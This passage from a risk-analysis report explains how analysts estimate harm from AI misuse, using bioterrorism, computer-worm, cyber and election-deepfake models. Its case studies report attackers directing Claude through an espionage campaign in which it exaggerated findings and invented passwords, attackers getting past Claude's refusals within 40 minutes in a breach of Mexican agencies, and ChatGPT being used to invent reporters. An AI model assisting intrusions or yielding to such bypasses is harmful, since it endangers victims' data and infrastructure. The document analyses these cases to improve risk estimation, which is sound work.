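The sum needs changes for other kinds of scenario. The date of mass unemployment depends on when employers have reorganised enough work, since no one is attempting to cause it. For the failure of AI-run power grids, the waiting time begins once operators have installed the systems, and a failure becomes more likely and larger as more operators install them. The stages can also overlap. Criminals may build their tools around today's models and swap in a better one on the day it appears, and adding a full adoption lag would then put the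 harm too late.

Analysts who ignore friction usually overestimate harm and expect it too soon. In the simple example, an analyst who left out the two-year lag would report 22% instead of 14%, and one who also forgot that most victims can restore their files would overstate the damage from each success. Treating friction as permanent leads analysts to underestimate harm and expect it too late. Suppose the true rate doubles every year, including during the lag. An analyst who assumed it would stay at 0.05 would report 14% instead of 75%. The analyst would be slow to discover the mistake, because there would be no attempts in the first two years and an 82% chance of no success in the third.

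Those directions reverse when the friction slows defenders. An analyst who forgets that hospitals install fixes slowly, or that governments argue before they act, will underestimate the harm. Each delay in a scenario therefore needs a note of whom it slows, how long it is likely to last and what might end it.

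## Combining the estimates into a distribution of harm

Working through a scenario gives an analyst estimates of how many people would attempt the attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. Many of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. Multiplying the best guesses gives a single number that hides this uncertainty, so analysts usually give each factor a range and combine the ranges into a distribution, which shows how likely different amounts of harm are.

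### Getting ranges from experts

Police records or insurance claims can supply some of the ranges. For the rest, the analyst has to ask specialists, and expert elicitation is a structured way of doing that. SaferAI used a procedure called the IDEA protocol for its cyber models. The protocol has four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate, with reasons.
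2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and reasons, with a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert, again working alone, gives a final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the final estimates.

The discussion is meant to reveal who has misread the question and who knows something the others don't. The experts don't have to agree, and working alone afterwards makes it easier for them to ignore a confident colleague.

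For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage showing how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The percentage is necessary because people mean different things by "plausible". If two experts both answer "5% to 20%", but one is 60% sure and the other 90% sure, the analyst should use a wider distribution for the first expert.

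Murray and colleagues note that experts asked for a best guess tend to report the value they consider most likely, which may be far from the probability-weighted average of the values they consider possible. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of ten attackers and a 30% chance of 1,000 will probably answer "ten", although the average is 307. The analyst therefore fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and works with the whole distribution.

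### Monte Carlo simulation

Suppose an analyst thinks that there will be 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts at a fraud each year, and that 0.1%, 1% or 10% of them will succeed. If all of these values are equally likely and the two factors are unrelated, there are nine equally likely results (all figures are invented):

| Successes per year | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% succeed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
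| 1% succeed | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% succeed | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Multiplying the middle values gives one success a year, which is also the median of the nine results. But the average is about 13.7, mostly because one case has 100 successes. Estimating the expected harm requires the average, and using the middle values instead would underestimate it almost fourteenfold.

Monte Carlo simulation does the same thing with many more values. A computer draws one value at random from the range for each factor, multiplies the values together and records the result, then repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. Sorting the results gives the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves a 90% range. The simulation shows how much uncertainty the guesses add up to, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

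The draws have to preserve any links between the factors. Suppose one expert expects ten attempts a year with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 10% chance. They predict 0.1 and 100 successes a year, which average about 50. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, it would often combine one expert's attempts with the other's success rate, and the average would fall to about 28. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using the same expert for every factor in a draw.

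### When one skill decides several steps

Links between the steps of an attack can matter even more. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers would succeed at each one. If the steps are independent, like coin tosses, about 3% of attackers complete the attack. But if one skill decides all five steps, the half who have it complete the attack, so the overall rate is 50% even though the success rate at each step is the same.

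Most real cases are in between. If half of the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the rest have a 10% chance, the average at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attackers complete all five steps. An analyst can get the same answer by estimating what share of the attackers who reach each step will pass it. Half of the attackers pass the first step. Most of those who pass are skilled, so 82% of them pass the second step, and about 90% of the remaining attackers pass each later step. Multiplying these figures gives 30%.

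SaferAI asks its experts to assume only that the attacker succeeded at the previous step. This works if the experts picture an attacker who has also passed all the earlier steps. In the example, an expert who considered only one earlier success would answer 82% every time, and the final figure would drop to 23%.

Righetti found the same problem when he used surgical error rates as a rough comparison for laboratory work. If a virus protocol has 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of a mistake at each, the chance of finishing is about 65%. He points out that this estimate is too low because it treats the steps as independent. A surgeon who has succeeded ten times is probably a good surgeon, and so is more likely to succeed the eleventh time.

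Assuming independence can also exaggerate the relative uplift from AI. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of the five steps from 50% to 70%. If the steps are independent, the overall chance rises from 3% to 17%, more than a fivefold increase. If one skill determines success at all five steps, the overall chance rises from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold increase. In that second case, an analyst who assumed independence would also greatly underestimate the attack's chance of success.

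### Long chains of cautious guesses

People tend to find detailed stories too believable, as Tversky and Kahneman showed. Splitting a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities can cause the opposite error. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a true chance of 80%, but experts say 60% because they don't want to sound alarmist. No single guess looks unreasonable. But the true chance of the whole attack is about 11%, and their combined estimate is 0.6%, which is 18 times too low.

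Never giving a step a probability above 90% has a similar effect. The estimated overall chance in a 20-step scenario could then not exceed about 12%, even for an attack that always works. An analyst could make almost any risk look negligible by adding enough steps.

The assumed error rate matters just as much. With a 3% error rate per step, Righetti's 14 steps have a 65% chance of all succeeding. With the 30% rate he uses elsewhere for unfamiliar and complex tasks, the chance falls to 0.7%. A result this sensitive provides little evidence about the risk unless someone has measured the error rate.

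Caution can also make an estimate too high. If a safety engineer rounds the probability of each of ten steps up from 80% to 90%, the overall estimate rises from 11% to 35%. Experts should give their honest estimates for the steps and leave any safety margin to whoever makes the final decision. It also helps to ask some of them for the overall chance before they see the steps. A large gap between that answer and the one calculated from the steps shows that something needs checking, though not which answer is wrong.

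### A bioterrorism model, line by line

Righetti's bioterrorism model is a good example to work through because he gives a value for every factor. It covers attacks in which one to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He first estimates how many people could carry out such an attack, then how many of them would try, how often a released virus would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

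He compares the current risk with a hypothetical future in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning. In this future, a trial has found that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months, and expert judges have rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Hong and colleagues found no comparable increase in their trial of mid-2025 models. The scenario also assumes no new safeguards.

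The table gives his central values, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row multiplies the others together.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could manage the rest of the attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
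| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a successful release per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The last row adds up to about a 0.8% chance of a release each year without AI, and 5.7% with it. Righetti estimates that about 20% of releases would cause an epidemic. He bases this on a 40% chance that a suitable virus design is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which multiply to 16%. The annual chance of an epidemic is therefore about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it.

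His simulation gives almost the same figures, 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it. But the 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it.

In the simulation, AI makes about 11 times as many people capable of the attack, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than specialists are. Based on the figures in the table, PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters today to about a fifth in the AI scenario, where graduates account for 60%.

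The 1% laboratory success rate for graduates already accounts for those who give up. The median answers in a survey Righetti used implied that 63% of successful graduates would come from the small minority who persist for at least a year.

Righetti labels the third row of his summary table as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the values are success rates. Taking the label literally would raise the risk with AI from 1.1% to about 2.7%. He also writes that he raised the success rate in this row for less skilled people from about 20% to 50%, because those who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable than average, but his tables use 26% or 33%. At 50%, the risk with AI would be about 2%.

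#### From epidemics to deaths

Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million based on natural epidemics. Multiplying that average by 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000, which is the median of his simulated results. If those results have the lopsided shape that usually comes from multiplying several uncertain factors (a lognormal distribution), his 90% range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies an average of about 8,000. With AI, his median is 14,000, and the average would be nearer 58,000.

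Righetti's estimates imply a better than 99.8% chance that no such epidemic will start in a given year without AI, and a small chance of one that kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people. The 35,000 is a high estimate of the long-run yearly average, so a single year could be worse.

Severity matters more in his second scenario, in which AI also helps discover more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but median yearly deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

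#### Which version to use

The web page for the report, also by Righetti, says that AI might raise the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the PDF, those numbers are the median estimates of 11 reviewers, while his own are 0.15% and 1.0%. Neither version has a date showing which is current. The PDF is better to use because readers can check its results against the values for each factor.

### How far the result moves

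The next table shows the annual chance of an epidemic from all three groups when two values for graduates change. Everything else stays at Righetti's central values without AI.

| Graduates who could make the virus | 0.003 per million try | 0.03 per million try | 0.3 per million try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| 10% | 0.16% | 0.44% | 3.3% |

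From the central values, raising either value tenfold increases the total risk less than threefold. Raising both tenfold increases it about 20-fold. An analyst who tested one factor at a time would miss most of this effect. Righetti considers it plausible that the two would rise together.

His own simulations show the same pattern in deaths. If 10% of graduates could make the virus, the median would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year, the median would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

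Lowering both values has little effect, because the risk from PhDs remains. Their intent is also very uncertain, with a range of 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people per year. Changing that number alone moves the total risk from about 0.05% to 1.2%, even without AI. A better laboratory trial would not narrow this part of the range.

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) to review the model and give their own values. Their medians were close to his, but they had read his reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Even so, some individuals' 90% ranges didn't overlap at all. Their uncertainty grew with each stage of the calculation. The typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

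Group medians can also be hard to reconcile. In the specialists' median estimates, AI would triple the annual chance of an epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but raise expected deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000. The median for each question may come from a different person, so the two medians together may not reflect any one specialist's view.

### Computer worms

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the risk from worms that lock, erase or corrupt data. The best-known cases are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, which they think caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. They estimate that worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost about $100 billion.

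They identify one main bottleneck, which is developing an "elite exploit", a way of attacking widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone having to click on anything. Events in 2017 were close to an experiment in removing that bottleneck. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months other attackers had used them in both worms. Attackers were evidently able to complete the remaining steps once the exploits were freely available.

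Halstead and Righetti also think that many people would be willing to launch a worm. Individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder. This history is better evidence of intent than any available for engineered epidemics, although the hackers may not have wanted to destroy data.

They then imagine that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months. They assume that the AI is an open-weight model without safeguards. They estimated the added risk in two ways:

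- A risk model combined attackers' abilities, their willingness and the damage a worm would do. AI increased the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.
- A survey asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about the overall risk. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

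Using both methods is a good way to guard against a badly designed model, but the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The model's damage figure covers only the first major worm, while the survey's covers all of them. Each survey round also had only 17 to 21 respondents, who had read an earlier version of the report. Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as guides to the order of magnitude, which seems right.

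The respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The median respondent thought that keeping the model behind a company's safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving it to trusted defenders four months before releasing it openly, but several doubted that four months was long enough.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI's nine scenarios, from invoice fraud to state espionage, use the same basic equation but connect it directly to AI test scores. Murray and colleagues chose the scenarios, laid out the steps, and then completed four more stages.

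The first step was to estimate the baseline from incident data, case studies, and reports by police and security companies. Most of the data came from before attackers used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert checked each model.

Next, they chose two tests that could indicate how much AI would help. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither directly measures skills such as deceiving employees, so the experts had to guess how success on these tests would carry over to other kinds of tasks.

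Murray and colleagues then asked the experts to turn test results into risk estimates. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a ransomware gang is to get into a small company's network if its AI can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. One scenario had ten factors, each with five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, twice. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to make estimates for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies.

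Doing the same for the other scenarios would have taken too long, so the team used AI-simulated experts for those estimates. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, the team combined everything in a Monte Carlo simulation.

With the best AI available in late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. The reason for the increase varied by scenario and could be more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success or greater damage. AI didn't consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

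#### Where the experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI's assumed abilities increased. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious limit. If experts' answers range from 30% to 60% for a success rate and from 100 to 10,000 for the number of attackers, almost all the uncertainty in the total comes from the second range.

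Probabilities are not always the easier part to estimate, however. They can be extremely small, and Righetti's intent rates vary a hundredfold. An analyst should compare the ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate for each factor before deciding which factor needs more research.

Some answers suggested that the task was difficult. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value that was a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should usually have been less confident, but some showed almost no sign of this.

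The simulated experts matched the human ones fairly well on probabilities, with an average difference of 6% or less, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'.

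The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same AI model playing different roles. They sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, which makes little sense when the more capable system can do everything the other can. The simulated experts provided the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, so the totals for those eight may well be too low.

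#### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because they have bypassed a company's safeguards or use an altered open-weight model. They also calculate marginal risk as if every attacker in the scenario used AI. These assumptions are reasonable for estimating the harm that could occur without any protection, but they will overstate the harm when safeguards work or criminals are slow to adopt the tools.

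The models also keep defences constant as AI improves, but companies may use AI to repair their software, and heavy losses may persuade them to spend more on security. Suppose AI doubles both the number of attacks and their success rate, and defenders then use AI to bring the success rate back to its original level. The harm would double, but a model with fixed defences would show it quadrupling.

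Leaving out reactions can also make the estimate too low. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals may take it up, as the earlier examples of switching showed. An expert asked only about existing gangs may not include these newcomers. The late-2025 results are also for AI systems that are now well behind the best ones.

### Asking about the parts or the whole

A more basic objection is that these models rely mostly on expert guesses. Nobody has measured how often a certain kind of gang completes a certain step with an AI that can solve a particular puzzle. If the analyst has to rely on guesses anyway, they might do better to describe the AI system to experts and ask how much total damage they expect. The experts could then allow for new criminals, better defences or government action, even if the analyst had not thought to include them.

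The comparison with nuclear power only partly answers this, because in many AI scenarios the estimates for individual parts are nearly as uncertain as the estimate of the overall risk. In a nuclear plant, engineers can test valves and pumps separately, then use a model to combine the measured failure rates into an estimate of a risk that nobody could observe directly.

The main argument for detailed models is that narrow questions are easier to think about. Two experts who predict very different total losses may disagree about the facts, or they may be imagining different attacks. Separate questions help show which. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed figures lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. The details also help defenders, who need to know whether most of the added risk comes from more attackers or from a higher success rate.

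But if experts agree on every step and still predict very different losses, they must disagree about how the steps fit together or what the model leaves out. The analyst has settled that question for them by choosing the model. Adding missing connections, such as the effect of profits on the number of attackers, would help only if someone could estimate them reasonably well.

For biological risk, a larger survey can be compared with a detailed model. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which was conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions. According to Righetti, it included 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, most of whom answered without seeing his estimates. He reports that their answers were roughly similar to his model's result for the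 scenario in which AI also helps to discover viruses.

This is better evidence than the agreement of his 11 reviewers, who had read his reasoning. It still isn't fully independent, because he worked on both studies. The respondents also had no record of similar attacks to learn from, so the survey and the model could both be wrong in the same direction.

The survey also shows that a narrow question can confuse people. When asked whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already existed, respondents split between low and high probabilities. Some who answered above 95% pointed to past pandemic viruses, such as the one that causes COVID-19. But a virus that spread when people had no immunity to it would not necessarily cause another epidemic. Righetti therefore gave these answers little weight.

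### Estimating when a capability will arrive

Even if experts judge the effect of a capability well, they may be wrong about when the capability will arrive. In the worm survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at developing exploits than earlier models.

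They did not claim that AI had already reached the threshold. They had not studied Mythos's exploit abilities in depth, and Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would reach the threshold.

An analyst should therefore keep the estimate of timing separate from the estimate of harm. Suppose experts expect $2 billion of damage a year without a certain capability and $8 billion with it, and think there is a 10% chance that attackers will have it next year. The expected damage next year is $2.6 billion. If a new model then gives attackers the capability, the analyst can replace the 10% with 100% and raise the estimate to $8 billion. An analyst who had asked only for next year's expected damage would have to ask the experts again.

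## Checking an estimate against what has happened

A full risk scenario for an engineered epidemic includes estimates for ordinary years, such as how many people attempt an attack, where they fail and how much damage the smaller successes do. Analysts can compare these estimates with records, whereas they can't wait for an epidemic to test the rest of the model.

### Applying the scenario to past years

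To check an estimate, the analyst picks a past date, enters into the model only what people knew then, and compares the output with what happened next. In the hypothetical fraud used to illustrate the risk equation, criminals make 100 attempts a year and 3% succeed, so the model predicts three successes a year. If police records for 2022 show none, the estimate may be too high, or the police may have missed some frauds. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the estimate were right, a year with no successes would happen only about 5% of the time.

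The number of attempts and the success rate need checking as well as the total. A hundred attempts with a 3% success rate and ten attempts with a 30% rate both give three successes, so the total can look right when both factors are wrong by a factor of ten. The mistake would matter when estimating the effect of AI, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Help with the attack itself could raise a 3% rate more than thirtyfold, but a 30% rate only about threefold.

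Hindsight spoils many of these tests. An analyst who has read about WannaCry will include a step for leaked exploits, and the model will then "predict" WannaCry. It is fairer to set some incidents aside before building the model and use them only for the test. Incidents from the years before attackers had useful AI can be used to test only the baseline. To test the uplift, the analyst needs a period when a tool was already available, such as 2023. Phishing reports did not jump that year, though a model that assumed AI made fluent emails easy to produce would have predicted a jump.

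A 90% range should contain the true figure about nine times in ten. Checking one scenario against a past year can't show whether an analyst's ranges are too narrow, but checking ten against the same year might. If only five of the ten ranges contain the recorded figure, the analyst should widen the ranges in forecasts for future years too.

### Writing down what should be visible

For future years, the analyst should record in advance what people would see, and by when, if the scenario were right. The list below gives these signs for an invented scenario in which gangs use AI agents to steal identity records and use those records to open bank accounts, causing $500 million in losses a year by the end of 2028.

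| Assumption | What should be visible | Revise the estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| More gangs try | By mid-2027, AI company logs, police reports and insurance claims all rise | Only one of the three rises |
| Gangs use what they steal | Within a year of a large theft, banks report more accounts in stolen names | Two large thefts lead to no increase |
| Banks keep their present checks | New customers still prove who they are with the kind of details that gangs steal | Several large banks change their checks |
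| Gangs need a closed model | AI companies keep finding and banning them | An open-weight model completes the same attack in a test |

The analyst should recheck the estimate whenever a new model is released or a large theft occurs. A fixed review date is also useful, because slow changes, such as better checks at banks, may never make the news.

Evidence can also become scarcer, because company logs don't cover attackers who move to open-weight models. To help make up for this, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers so that researchers can study them.

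### AI deception in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said that AI was amplifying manipulated information. According to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, the credit-rating firm Moody's warned that July that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) could mislead voters in a close American election. In the scenario behind such warnings, AI makes fakes cheap, many more people make them, and enough voters believe them to do serious damage.

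Kapoor and Narayanan compared this with the record in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They went through all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of them, they found no intent to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned version of it to talk to voters. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, and never got above a few hundred dollars. (Four of the 39 were financial scams rather than political messages.)

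People who wanted to deceive voters mostly used older methods. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election, found "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly cut or slowed-down videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to one.

WIRED's collection was far from complete. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, by Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, assembled 231 deepfakes from the American election alone. The count of 78 is therefore not a reliable measure of how many deepfakes there were, and counting them can't establish how many votes they changed. Kapoor and Narayanan also classified the cases themselves, after predicting that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation. Their conclusion that the effect was much smaller than feared still looks right, because a wave large enough to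 decide elections would have been hard to overlook.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer two explanations for what the forecasters missed. They argue that the bottleneck was always getting a fake in front of people, rather than making one, and that AI did not make distribution easier. They add that people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe. Those people will accept a crude fake, and making it more polished is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

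*Generative Propaganda* (2025) emphasizes motive more. Influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because hidden deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. For example, the Federal Communications Commission fined one person $6 million for a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A domestic consultant has to worry about lawsuits, but a foreign intelligence agency doesn't, so a scenario based on legal risk should treat the two separately. If distribution is the bottleneck, the risk will rise once AI helps with distribution. There is some early evidence of that. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated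 stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. A researcher who studies such operations said that legitimate outlets had published some of this work. OpenAI stopped the operation, and Ahmed gives no figures on how many readers believed the stories.

### Later elections

The warnings continued after 2024. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) quotes experts who called that year's uses of AI the "tip of the iceberg". Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York briefly posted a deepfake ad attacking Zohran Mamdani, and a Republican in Virginia debated an AI version of his opponent. Both targets won their elections. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* said the harmful effects could arrive in full in 2026.

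AI-made advertising did grow. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, most of them without a disclosure to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the campaign of a Republican congressman in Georgia made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to mock farmers. The risk to their reputations evidently did not deter every campaign.

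After the vote, KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported at least $187 million in spending on AI-made ads. Over 90% of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One Democratic strategist thought the ads had failed partly because they were absurd; one, for example, hid left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse.

The losses are weaker evidence than they seem. Almost all the money went to one side, in a year when that side did badly, so nobody can tell from the results whether an advertisement did nothing or turned a ten-point defeat into an eight-point one. A better test would be to show the advertisements in randomly chosen districts and compare the votes there with those in the other districts.

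Several of these forecasts are also hard to check. A statement that 2026 "could" be the year of harm is compatible with any result. A Republican strategist quoted by KPBS made a more specific prediction, that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI advertisements from ordinary ones. Researchers could test that by showing people both. Even if he is right, the 2024 record suggests that a lack of realism was not what limited the damage.

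### The espionage campaign of 2025

In cyberattacks, by contrast, obstacles fell sooner than many people had assumed. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations, and disclosed this that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

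The attackers stole private data and apparently passed their continuing access to other teams. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the financial damage, so the case is more useful for estimating the chance of a break-in than its cost.

News reports of the results differed widely. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* described a breach of at least 30 organisations, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the attack was ultimately prevented. An analyst who relied on only one of them would have put the success rate at 100% or at zero. If "a handful" means about five, the rate was roughly one in six. Anthropic itself first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per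 second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The main dispute was about how much Claude did on its own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, which people did. People also had to check Claude's findings, because it often exaggerated them and sometimes invented passwords.

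Outside experts disagreed about how significant this was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could save a similar amount of work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, found the individual attacks trivial but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them itself. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could check. Klein said the company had shared them privately.

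Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose the group spent 2,000 hours building its framework, and each target then took 100 hours, of which Claude did 85. With 30 targets, Claude did 85% of the attack work but only 51% of all the work. If the group reused the framework on 300 targets, Claude's share of the total would rise to about 80%. For a risk estimate, the number of targets each person can attack is more useful than any of these percentages. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

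The attackers' motive was also uncertain. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when doing so was likely to get them caught, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case is a poor guide to how often quieter groups use such models for attacks. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool available to them, but no public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

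### The breach of Mexican government agencies

A second case began within weeks. A small group broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to findings by the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit counted 195 million identity and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and nearly six million property records among the stolen data. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the identity and tax records must include companies, people who have died or duplicates.

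The attackers gave the AI systems more than 1,000 written requests, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Gambit attributed about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude. Claude refused some requests, but the attackers got past its safeguards in 40 minutes. An analyst who had counted those safeguards as a serious obstacle would have to revise the estimate, at least for the models of that time.

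Gambit and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of OpenAI's part. Gambit said the attackers used one of OpenAI's models to produce 2,597 reports on the stolen data. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its tools had refused the attempts that broke its rules.

The final harm is much less clear than the size of the theft. In February, Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attackers had done with the identities. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit's chief strategy officer said the attackers could just as easily have deleted everything. Deletion is a reasonable branch to add to a scenario, but not something to count as damage that happened. Gambit also had a commercial interest in the story, since it published its first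 findings alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding.

A second company, Dragos, examined one of the break-ins, at the water utility serving Monterrey. *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker compromised the utility's office network, where Claude identified a system connected to the industrial equipment as a valuable target. The attempt to get into that system failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment. Dragos also saw no new techniques, but AI cut days or weeks of programming to hours.

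Dragos also found that the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. In SaferAI's nine scenarios, only highly capable OC4 groups move from office computers to industrial controls. The Monterrey case suggests that less specialised attackers may now attempt this move, so an analyst should raise the estimated number of attempts, but the case gives no reason yet to think that those attempts would succeed.

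### What a quiet record can rule out

Both cyber cases left evidence, but for rarer attacks the analyst may know only that none has happened. The rule of three, the rule of thumb that gave an upper limit for the 10,000 specialists, also works for years. If there has been no attack of a certain kind in 20 years, it puts the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate at 3 ÷ 20, or about 15%.

The rule gives the highest attack rate at which a quiet record would not be surprising. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the limit is 3 ÷ *n*. Bringing the limit down to 1% a year would take about 300 quiet years.

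A single year without an attack barely changes an estimate of how likely attacks are. Suppose an analyst considers it equally likely that the yearly chance of an attack is 1% or 15%. After one year without an attack, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises from 50% to 54%. After 20 such years, it reaches 95%. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 1%, even 20 years without an attack raise the probability of the lower figure only to 55%.

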